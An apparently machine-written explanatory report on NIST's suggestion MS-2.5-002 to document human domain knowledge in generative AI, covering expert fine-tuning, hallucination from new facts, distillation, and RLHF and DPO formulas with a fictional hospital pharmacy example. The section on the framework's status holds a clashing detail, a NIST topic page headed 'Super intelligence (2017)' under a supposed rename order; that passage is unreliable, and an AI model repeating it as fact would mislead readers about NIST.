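# Documenting Human Domain Knowledge in Generative AI Systems

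## The request to document human knowledge, and how a generative system is built

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other content in response to a request. Some of what they do well comes from training on a very large general collection of material. The rest comes from people who add their knowledge of a field. For example, a pharmacist writes sample answers, a lawyer picks the documents the system will search, or a manager decides which questions must go to a person. In this report, human domain knowledge means knowledge that people add deliberately to improve a system's output. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, asked organisations to document how much of it they use. The request is one row of a table in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a profile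 that applies the agency's general risk framework to generative AI.

The row has the number MS-2.5-002. In it NIST suggests that organisations record "the extent to which human domain knowledge is employed to improve" the performance of a generative AI system. Five examples follow:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people compare answers, and developers train the model towards the kind of answer that people preferred;
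- fine-tuning: developers train the model further on chosen examples of good answers;
- retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): software finds relevant passages in a document collection and passes them to the model with the question;
- content moderation: filters or human reviewers block or change what goes in or comes out;
- business rules: an organisation sets explicit conditions that fix what the system does in a given case.

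NIST introduces the five with "e.g.", so the list is not exhaustive. NIST doesn't name grading criteria written by experts or the standing instructions that an operator places before every question, but both fit the description just as well.

"Extent" is hard to interpret because NIST does not specify a unit for it. An organisation could count people, hours or examples, or it could try to measure how much worse the system would do without the added knowledge. Effort can be a very poor measure of effect. For example, a pharmacist may need ten minutes to write a rule that changes more answers than a thousand training examples do. The phrase about improving performance suggests measuring the effect, but an organisation that reported only hours could fairly say that it had followed the wording.

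### The place of the action in the framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with categories and subcategories. In the action's number, MS stands for "measure", 2.5 for the subcategory and 002 for the second suggestion under it.

Under MEASURE 2.5, an organisation should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before deploying it. A valid system does what its makers claim, and a reliable one does so consistently. The organisation should also document how far the system's results generalise beyond the conditions in which developers built it.

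The human knowledge that goes into a generative system affects where it performs well. Suppose a tax adviser's assistant does very well on inheritance tax because two specialists wrote several hundred sample answers on the subject. The test results are real, but they don't reliably predict how it will handle questions about customs duty, or about inheritance tax after the law changes. Someone who knows which topics the specialists covered can predict these weak spots, but the overall score alone isn't enough to do so.

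For the work under MEASURE 2.5, NIST lists both domain experts and the people who carry out testing, evaluation, validation and verification. So the people who supply the knowledge should presumably help record it.

### From the April draft to the July final

NIST published the initial public draft of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. The draft numbered the action on documenting human domain knowledge MS-2.5-005 and gave RLHF, fine-tuning, content moderation and business rules as examples. In the final version, released on 26 July, NIST added retrieval-augmented generation to the examples and entered "Human-AI Configuration" in the risk column, which had been empty.

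NIST added retrieval to several other rows in the same revision, including its advice on choosing a model, checking data and describing a model. It also gave risk labels to many actions that had none in the draft. The change therefore looks like part of a general tidying-up rather than a rethinking of human knowledge in particular. It still matters in practice, because under the draft's wording an organisation could more easily have overlooked the documents from which its system takes its answers.

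NIST also cut the actions under MEASURE 2.5 from twelve to six, and those under MEASURE 2.8, on transparency and accountability, from fifteen to four. It removed MS-2.8-003, a suggestion that organisations document where in the data pipeline they use human labour. It also dropped a suggestion from the subcategory on fairness and bias to document the credentials and qualifications of the people involved. The final version reuses some of the draft's numbers for different actions, so MS-2.5-005 now concerns the origin of data and MS-2.8-003 concerns tools for tracing digital content.

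Labour and domain knowledge overlap but are not the same thing. A worker who draws boxes around tablets in thousands of photographs does a great deal of labour but needs little knowledge of pharmacy. A professor can supply knowledge with hardly any labour by correcting a dosing rule in a short conversation. An organisation can therefore follow MS-2.5-002 faithfully without ever mentioning the worker who drew the boxes.

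### What the record is probably for

NIST does not explain the action, so its purpose has to be inferred from the neighbouring rows. In the row directly above, NIST warns against drawing conclusions about performance from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments. In MS-2.3-001, it advises organisations to consider a model's baseline results on standard tests when they choose a model to fine-tune or to connect to documents. A reader with that baseline and a record of what people then added could begin to work out how much of a good result came from the additions, and how far that result is likely to carry over to other settings.

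The risk label, "Human-AI Configuration," suggests a somewhat different worry. This risk, one of twelve in the profile, covers arrangements in which people treat a system as more human than it is, rely on it too much, develop an aversion to it or become emotionally entangled with it. NIST puts the same label on MS-2.5-004, which concerns human images and mentions of human feelings in a system's interface. On this reading, the danger is that users will credit the system with expertise that pharmacists put there, then trust it on questions the pharmacists never addressed.

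Other rows cover checks and records related to human input. Under MS-2.5-005, an organisation checks where its training and test data came from. Under MS-2.8-002, it keeps the instructions it gave to annotators, the people who write, compare, grade or label material for a model. Under MS-2.9-002, it describes its approach to RLHF, fine-tuning and retrieval, among other details about the model. An organisation could do all of this without documenting how much humans contributed, which MS-2.5-002 covers.

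Of these purposes, validity has the best support. NIST placed the action under MEASURE 2.5 in both versions, whereas the label first appeared in a revision that changed many of the table's labels. There is little need to choose between the purposes, though, because the user who trusts the system too much is the one harmed when a result fails to generalise.

### The status of the framework

NIST intends both the *AI Risk Management Framework* and the profile for voluntary use. The agency states on the framework's web page that version 1.0, released on 26 January 2023, "is being revised", but it had published no replacement as of early December 2026. According to NIST, the White House used its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. MS-2.5-002 covers none of these subjects, but its wording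 could still change.

The practical guidance will take longer because NIST will update the playbook that accompanies the framework after it has revised the framework itself, according to a notice at the top of *Measure*, one part of the playbook. The terminology is also changing. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported a September order to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". NIST's topic page is now headed *Super intelligence* (2017) but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

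### How a generative system is built

MS-2.5-002 concerns the performance of a whole AI system, not just its model. The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers called parameters that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. The system is the model together with everything around it in use, such as documents, instructions, rules, tools and filters.

NIST's usage is not entirely consistent here. In a footnote to the profile, NIST says "generative AI" generally means generative foundation models, which are trained on broad data and usable for many purposes. But retrieval, moderation and business rules mostly operate outside the model, so the action makes sense only if "system" has a wider meaning. That meaning fits NIST's general framework, which defines an AI system broadly, as a machine or other engineered system that produces predictions, recommendations, decisions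 or similar outputs for given objectives.

Building starts with the base model. Developers collect a huge quantity of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. For every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of

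−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over the positions t in the collection, where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, to pharmacy or to being helpful. A base model acquires a good deal of pharmacy anyway, because a model that encodes something about medicines predicts text about medicines better. As NIST notes in the profile, prediction of this kind can produce accurate text, and it can also produce text that is false or inconsistent.

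Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further on sample answers, on human comparisons between answers, and on tasks where a program or another model can score the result. This training changes the model's parameters, so what people contributed at this stage becomes part of the model and can't be removed by deleting a file.

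The remaining parts do not change the model's parameters. An operator, which is an organisation that uses a model (for example, a hospital that licenses one), can usually add them without the developer's help. The operator connects a retrieval collection, the set of documents the system searches. It writes system instructions, which direct the model on matters such as scope and tone. It also programs business rules, often as ordinary software, and sets up moderation filters under a written policy.

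When a question arrives, these parts typically run in a different order from the one in which people built them:

1. A filter checks the question and may block it.
2. A business rule may catch the question and send it to a person, in which case the model never receives it.
3. Search software pulls relevant passages from the retrieval collection.
4. The system joins the instructions, the passages and the question into one long text, and the model generates an answer from it, token by token.
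5. A further filter or rule checks the answer before the user sees it.

Many products also let the model use tools, such as a calculator, and repeat part of this loop several times. In all products, the user sees one answer and cannot easily tell which part of the system determined it. A refusal, for example, may come from post-training, an instruction, a rule or a filter, and may look much the same in each case.

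### Knowledge from general text and knowledge added on purpose

Everything a base model has learned about medicine goes back to people, who wrote the textbooks, package leaflets and forum posts. If all of that counted as human domain knowledge in NIST's sense, documenting it would not distinguish one system from another, since every system would depend on it almost entirely. The words "employed to improve" limit the action to knowledge that somebody deliberately added to improve the system's output.

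The boundary between human input and general training is not always clear. Developers choose what goes into the general collection, and one who doubles the share of medical journals to get better medical answers has made a deliberate choice, even though the journals' authors never had a model in mind. It seems right to record that choice as human input and to treat the millions of pages that nobody singled out as general training. Synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model, is harder to classify. If experts trained that other model, their knowledge reaches the new one indirectly, and the organisation at the end of the chain may not know that they exist.

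A correct answer does not show where the system got the knowledge. For example, the usual maximum daily dose of paracetamol for adults appears on many public web pages and probably also in a hospital's own dosing guide. A system with access to the guide may give the right figure because of the guide, or it might have given the same figure without it. To find out, somebody has to remove the guide and ask again.

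### Explicit and tacit knowledge

People also differ in how far they can put what they know into words. Explicit knowledge is knowledge a person can state, such as a dose table, a list of unsafe drug combinations, or a legal deadline. Tacit knowledge shows in what a skilled person does, though that person may be unable to state it. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "we can know more than we can tell". For example, an experienced pharmacist might glance at a prescription, sense that something is wrong, and work out the reason only afterwards, if at all.

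Documents and business rules can only contain what someone has put into words. Sample answers and comparisons can also carry some tacit knowledge, because the expert writes a good answer or picks the better of two without having to explain the choice. They still leave out anything that never gets into the text, such as what the pharmacist notices in the patient's face. Rubrics, which are lists of written criteria with points for each, are an attempt to state an expert's judgement explicitly.

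An organisation can file a copy of a dose table with its date and author, but for a pharmacist's judgement it can only record the circumstances: who judged, what qualifications and instructions they had, how many answers they compared and how often they agreed with each other. NIST's separate suggestion to keep the instructions given to annotators is useful because it preserves part of this record.

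The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, and the known difficulty in building them was getting knowledge out of experts. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections, used some five hundred rules of the form "if the organism has these properties, then there is suggestive evidence that it is this one". Specialists in the new trade of knowledge engineering interviewed doctors, wrote down rules, ran the program on real cases and went back to the doctors when it went wrong. Often an expert mentioned an exception only after the program had failed to account for it. In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, called acquiring knowledge from experts its bottleneck. Generative models ease the bottleneck, since general text supplies much of the knowledge and experts can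 teach by example. But expert systems had the advantage that their rules were a record of what people had contributed, and a user of MYCIN could ask for the rule behind a conclusion and read it. The parameters of a generative model provide no such readable record, so organisations have to keep one separately.

### A fictional example: the pharmacy assistant

Suppose a hospital's pharmacy department runs an assistant for nurses and doctors. They type questions about doses, drug interactions, and how to store and prepare medicines, and the assistant answers in a few sentences. The hospital licenses the model from an outside developer and has added to it.

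| Part of the assistant | What people put into it | Who could document it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | General text, none of it chosen by the hospital | The developer |
| The developer's post-training | Answers, comparisons and grades from people the hospital has never met | The developer |
| Further training for the hospital | Sample answers, comparisons and rubrics from the hospital's pharmacists | The hospital, with the developer's help |
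| Retrieval collection | The formulary (the list of medicines that the hospital approves) and local dosing protocols | The pharmacy department |
| System instructions | Directions on scope, on tone and on citing the protocol | The pharmacy and IT departments |
| Business rules | Conditions such as "pass every dosing question about a newborn to the pharmacist on duty" | The pharmacy department |
| Moderation filter | A written policy on what to block, such as requests for lethal doses | The hospital, or the filter's supplier |

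The hospital can describe the lower rows in as much detail as it likes, but it must rely on what the developer chooses to disclose for the top two. A good part of the assistant's skill may come from what those two rows cover.

To test the assistant, pharmacists at the hospital wrote 200 questions of the kind that ward staff ask. Writing them takes domain knowledge, but they are used to measure the system, not to improve it, so they fall outside MS-2.5-002, though only as long as the questions and close copies of them stay out of the training material. In its April draft, NIST suggested checking for undocumented overlap between training and test data, but it dropped that suggestion from MEASURE 2.5 in the final version. A hospital pharmacy would still do well to check, because in a small department the same people may well write both the sample answers and the test.

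## Fine-tuning on answers written by experts

The hospital's pharmacists can add their knowledge most directly by writing the answers they want the assistant to give. The developer then trains the model to produce similar answers. Developers usually do this fine-tuning early in post-training, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT in 2022, and add other kinds of human input afterwards.

### From the question list to the trained model

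The first step is to choose the questions. The best ones resemble what users will ask, as Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook on post-training, so the pharmacy would do better to take questions from its log of calls from the wards than from an exam book. Because experts' time is expensive, some developers send them only the hard cases. For *MedXIAOHE* (2026), a medical model that handles images as well as text, several independent models answer each question, and the question goes to a human annotator only if the answers differ substantially or leave a key medical point unclear. This saves a lot of work but misses questions on which all the models make the same mistake.

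The organisation then recruits the experts and tells them what it wants. It helps to specify who counts as an expert, because the word is vague. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) used one medical doctor and four PhD-level biomedical researchers, none of whom knew the study's hypotheses or the model's design. Written instructions settle points that experts would otherwise decide differently, such as how long an answer should be, whether to cite the protocol, and what to do when the nurse hasn't given the patient's weight.

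Other experts should review the answers. *FinChain* (2025) is a test of financial reasoning, but its review procedure would also suit a training set. Ten people with financial training, seven of them graduate students, all checked the same 20 problem templates to agree on a standard. They then divided up the remaining 270, with one reviewer for each. They found errors in 29 of the 290, although the templates had already passed validation. An error rate of one in ten would be serious in answers used for fine-tuning, because the model would learn the errors too.

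Finally, the developer trains the model. For a question x and an expert's answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers the loss

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

added up over all the examples. This is the formula used to train the base model, except that the sum covers only the answer. As Lambert explains, developers leave the question's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to answer questions and not to write them.

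Suppose a nurse asks whether it is safe to crush a modified-release morphine tablet for a patient with a feeding tube. A pharmacist writes: "No. Crushing releases the whole dose at once, which can be fatal. Ask the prescriber to switch to an oral solution." If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, that token adds about 1.6 to the loss (using natural logarithms). Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the token adds only about 0.1. The same calculation applies to each later token in the answer, given the question and the pharmacist's preceding tokens.

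Every token has the same weight in this sum, although "no" matters far more to the patient than "the" does. The sum also penalises a model that would have given the same advice in different words, so the model learns the pharmacist's phrasing as well as their knowledge of pharmacy.

### Facts, form and judgement

The morphine answer contains the fact that crushing this kind of tablet releases the whole dose at once. It also has a form: three short sentences that give the verdict, then the reason, then what to do. And it shows professional judgement. The nurse asked only about crushing, but the pharmacist suggested an alternative because a patient in pain still needs the medicine.

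Training on the answer can teach all three, and the difference matters for documentation. If the model learned mainly form from the hospital's examples, they explain why the assistant is brief and well organised but not why it is right about morphine.

Judgement is the hardest to isolate. *MERLIN-DDx* (2026) trained models on written-out diagnostic reasoning, and their scores for naming the right diagnoses rose by 7 to 9 points. Some of that gain came from getting used to the task and its output format. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, the researchers also trained control models on the same cases and answers with the reasoning removed. Any organisation that wants to credit a gain to its experts' reasoning needs a control like this.

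*MedCaseReasoning* (2025) gives some evidence that clinicians' reasoning can teach a model something that synthetic reasoning doesn't. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on reasoning extracted from published case reports. The models became better at diagnosis and reproduced more of the clinicians' reasons, including one model that had already been trained on synthetic medical reasoning. But better answers don't prove that a model has learned to reason as the expert did. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) found that reasoning used for training need not be correct, or even readable, to raise a model's accuracy.

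### The claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches form

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known version of this claim in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 questions with answers. They took 750 from web forums and how-to sites, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems, and rated them as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%. The LIMA model also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

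From this the researchers argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from general text, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. The experiment supports the claim about format well but the claim about knowledge much less, because crowd workers judging travel plans and short stories will reward a clear, friendly answer and may not notice a technical mistake. A thousand examples also can't contain many facts, so the experiment doesn't show what a larger set written by specialists could add.

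Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part directly, defining it as whatever a base model could gain from changes to its output layer alone. These changes made the model safer and less toxic, but it still fell well short of the fully trained model on school mathematics and a test of truthfulness.

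Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that useful knowledge need not sit where the output layer can reach it. They propose a different measure, the length of the shortest program that brings a given model up to a given score:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's parameters and P the program, which might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra parameters. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked.

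Some of the programs they found were very short. Without adaptation, the base models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and even much longer ones hardly improved on that. Both camps are therefore partly right, since a little information can produce most of the gain, but the last few percentage points may require much more.

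Post-training as a whole also changed more than the format. The best mathematics score the researchers could get from one small model rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after. Part of that rise may come from practice, since the developers included the test's training problems in post-training.

These results make "mostly form" plausible for subjects that general text covers well, such as school mathematics and translation into French. The claim can hardly hold for a hospital's local dosing protocol. If the general text never included the protocol, no half-kilobyte program can elicit it, and somebody has to supply the facts.

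"Superficial" is also a misleading word to use in a record of human input, because a prompt or a few examples can contain little information and still raise a model's score from under 30% to over 70%.

### Training on facts that are new to the model

Supplying new facts through fine-tuning can make a model more likely to make false statements, an error that researchers call hallucination. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using simple questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before training, they put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S base model many times, with ten different prompts. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

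The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training early, before it had learned many of them, the unknown facts did almost no harm. When they continued, accuracy on the test questions fell roughly in a straight line:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model had learned, each as a share of the whole training set. A model trained only on unknown facts did worst. On test questions the original model had always answered correctly, it scored 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after long training. Removing the unknown facts from the mixed training sets prevented most of this damage.

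*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The researchers trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set first rose to 93%, as the model learned the format, and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when the training set contained only known facts.

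They also found two remedies. One was to update only the attention layers, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens. The model then learned how to answer but took in only about 1% of the new facts, which is good evidence that form and facts can be taught separately. The other was to penalise the model during training for drifting from its earlier predictions. It then learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points.

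New facts did the most damage when their names resembled names already in the model's training data. Invented places with city-like names impaired the model's answers about real cities, whereas a million facts about random strings of characters did almost no harm. This is a concern for pharmacy, because generic drug names share stems by design (ramipril, lisinopril, perindopril). The effect may not be as large there, but a hospital that trains its assistant on new medicines should retest it on the old ones.

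Most sample answers are less extreme than lists of unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, its accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below where it started.

Even when fine-tuning works, the model may not be able to use a new fact in other contexts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned models correctly answered up to 80% of questions similar to their training data, but none about newly introduced things with uncommon names and none that needed more advanced reasoning. According to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), mixing old facts into the training data only partly solves the problem. Supplying the information along with the question often works better. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with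 Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.9 points on average, less than the gain from giving the model the relevant information when it answered. A hospital would therefore do well to use its documents for doses that change, and sample answers mainly for form and judgement.

### Expert answers compared with other training data

Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT appeared, sets of about 10,000 human-written examples gave the best results. Large synthetic sets now do better on most tasks. In specialist fields, one might still expect answers written by professionals to give better results.

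In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) tested this on hospital discharge summaries. Most of the team worked at Abridge, which makes documentation software for clinicians. They used 5,821 hospital stays from a public collection of patient records to train three small models to write the part of the summary that describes what happened during the stay. They trained one version of each model on what clinicians originally wrote and another on AI drafts edited to match the clinicians' text. GPT-5.5 simulated the edits because no real ones were public. The team trained further versions on the same drafts after reversing some or all of the edits that the patient's earlier notes didn't support.

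Training on the clinicians' own text brought all three models closer to what clinicians write, on all three measures of agreement. It also made their summaries less faithful to the patient's notes, again for every model and on every measure. The edited drafts had much the same effect. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training material | Agreement with clinicians' text (0–1) | Statements supported by the notes (0–1) | Accuracy score (1–5) |
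|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.253 | 0.900 | 3.39 |
| Edited drafts, all edits kept | 0.380 | 0.753 | 1.94 |
| Half of the unsupported edits reversed | 0.372 | 0.811 | 2.40 |
| All of the unsupported edits reversed | 0.371 | 0.880 | 3.32 |

The likely reason is that clinicians know things that are not in the notes, from examining the patient and talking to colleagues. A model trained on their text learns to include such details but has no source for them, so it makes them up. Reversing the unsupported edits removed most of the harm and kept nearly all the benefit.

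Jeong and colleagues also estimate that more than 45% of the notes in a sample of 30,000 real visits contained at least one such edit. Some details in the experiment may have looked unsupported only because the public collection lacks some notes, so the harm could be somewhat overstated.

The pharmacy could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a pharmacist answers a question from the call log, remembers that the patient had poor kidney function, and recommends half the usual dose without saying why. The answer is right for that patient, but the model learns to halve the dose.

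Other comparisons favour synthetic data but are harder to interpret. In *SAGE* (2026), a model did substantially worse after training on existing medical exam sets, compiled by people, than after training on synthetic questions with full explanations. *SAGE* suggests that the exam sets were never designed for this kind of training. In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, a model trained on 1,223 synthetic records scored 0.79 out of 1 at finding psychiatric concepts, comparable to models trained on real records. The same records had produced a score of only 0.49 before the researchers filled in missing labels. Explanations and complete labels probably mattered more in these two cases than whether a person or a model wrote the text.

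For *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), Bashir, Khalid and colleagues had a model write questions and answers from German statutes. Models trained on them clearly outperformed the same models without this training. This shows that synthetic data can help, but not that it can replace answers written by lawyers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), language models labelled material in finance, law and biomedicine notably less well than human experts, though the gap may well have narrowed since.

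### Distillation and the lost authors

Training one model (the student) on answers written by another (the teacher) is called distillation. The method is now routine in specialist fields. According to the survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most fine-tuning data for legal models came from general models such as ChatGPT or GPT-4. The developers of *MedPsy* (2026), a family of small medical models, generated about ten million rows of training data, with answers from the much larger Baichuan-M3.

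Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can work very well. In *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*, a student with 8 billion parameters outscored its 70-billion-parameter teacher on questions that people had checked.

Using Baichuan-M3 as MedPsy's teacher model makes the original authors hard to trace. If doctors wrote or graded answers for Baichuan-M3, some of what they know, including their mistakes, is now in MedPsy. MedPsy's developers can name the teacher model, but they probably can't name those doctors or say what instructions they followed.

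A single training example often mixes human and model contributions. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* describes training data in which the examiner supplied a multiple-choice answer, a letter from A to D, and a model wrote a long explanation of the reasoning behind it. For *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), clinicians annotated a small set of rare-disease cases, and DeepSeek-R1 produced a much larger set using published guidelines. It would be misleading to describe either data set as "expert-written" or to omit the experts' contribution.

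An accurate record would separately count the answers that people wrote, the answers that a model wrote and people checked, and the answers that nobody checked. For model-written answers, it would also name the teacher model and its version. People can also contribute without writing answers. For *MeditronFO* (2026), four clinicians rewrote the prompts that a model used to generate the training questions. Their work influenced every generated question, but a count of expert-written answers would not include it.

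### What to record about expert-written answers

A reader needs to know who wrote the answers and what they were qualified to write about. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of how research papers describe their annotators, offers a usable scale that separates specialists from people with some relevant background, such as students in a related field, and includes a category for mixed groups. For the pharmacy, "pharmacists" would be too broad, because a specialist in cancer medicines may know little about medicines for newborns. Recording each author's specialty alongside the topics that author covered would be better.

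The hospital should also keep every version of the instructions, since a change halfway through can leave two styles of answer in the training set. It should record how many answers a second person reviewed, how many that person corrected, and what information the author had that the model would not have. Before training, it can put each question to the model several times, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and mark the answers that contain facts new to the model.

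Overlap with the test is the hardest item to check. For LIMA, one group of researchers wrote the training prompts and another wrote the test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues admit that the groups had been in close contact and that this shows in the data. The MeditronFO team drew its training cases from a separate pool and removed any that matched the test. This kind of text search finds copies and close paraphrases, but it won't show that the pharmacist who wrote the sample answer about crushing morphine tablets also wrote the test question about crushing oxycodone tablets. To find that kind of overlap among its 200 questions, the hospital needs to record who wrote each sample answer and each test question.

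## Reinforcement learning from human preferences

A pharmacist can usually pick the better of two answers faster than they can write a good one. Developers who use RLHF take advantage of this by turning people's choices into a score and training the model to raise it.

RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and for a while attracted most of the interest in post-training, but it is now one stage among several. According to Lambert, it mostly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and adds a smaller gain in capability. Developers can often use a program to check answers in mathematics and code, but a person has to judge whether advice to a nurse is clear and suitably cautious.

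### From two answers to a trained model

The developer starts with a set of questions and generates several answers to each. The answers differ because the system picks each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities. Suppose a nurse asks about a once-daily blood pressure tablet that a patient should have had six hours ago. Answer A is "Give it now, and the next one at the usual time." Answer B is "Ask the prescriber before giving it." An annotator reads both and chooses one. Competent pharmacists could disagree, since A is more useful on a busy ward and B is more cautious.

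Next, the developer trains a reward model, a network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. To connect rewards with choices, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.2, the formula gives A a 0.73 chance of winning the comparison, or about eight pharmacists in eleven. Training lowers the loss

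L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

averaged over all the comparisons. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the rewards or reverses it.

In this formula, the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability, and so would two dangerous answers if the better-written one had a reward one point higher. A high reward therefore means that annotators would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives, but all of the answers may be wrong.

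In the last step, the developer trains the model to earn high rewards without drifting too far from where it started. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, the aim is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the question, y the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the drift. It is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the answers that the model in training gives. The penalty weight β sets the cost of drifting.

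This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model gives each half the time. With a reward gap of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.5, the probability of A rises to exp(2) / [exp(2) + 1], or 0.88. Moving less would give up reward, and moving further would cost more in drift than it earned:

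| Probability of A | Average reward | Penalty (0.5 × KL) | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the starting model) | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the model would give A 73% of the time, as often as annotators prefer it. With a weight of 0.1, it would almost never give B. The weight therefore determines how much of a minority's judgement remains after training.

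Developers cannot list every possible answer, so they approximate the solution. They repeatedly generate answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the generative model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to leave out the reward model. They rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the model itself:

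r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can apply directly to the model:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)])

Here y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. In the example, A's probability rose from 0.5 to 0.88 and B's fell from 0.5 to 0.12. With β at 0.5, the difference inside σ is 1, the same as the earlier reward gap.

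In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation (DPO) did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling tone, summarising and holding a conversation. It is also simpler to run and more stable, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

The human input is the same as in RLHF, and so are any faults in the comparisons. Documenting it takes a little more care, though, because there is no separate reward model to test for odd preferences. Also, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, developers would often rather reuse a public set of comparisons than collect their own. They may then know very little about the people who made the choices.

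### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT study, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), made this way of training language models well known. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, selecting them partly for agreeing with the researchers' own rankings and for recognising sensitive content. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, most were under 35, most had a bachelor's or master's degree, and none had a doctorate. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

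The contractors contributed to two of the three training stages:

| Stage | What the contractors did | Questions and tasks used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Wrote sample answers | 12,725 |
| Reward model | Ranked 4 to 9 answers to each one | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing further; the reward model scored the answers | 31,144 |

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the number of comparisons was far larger than 33,207.

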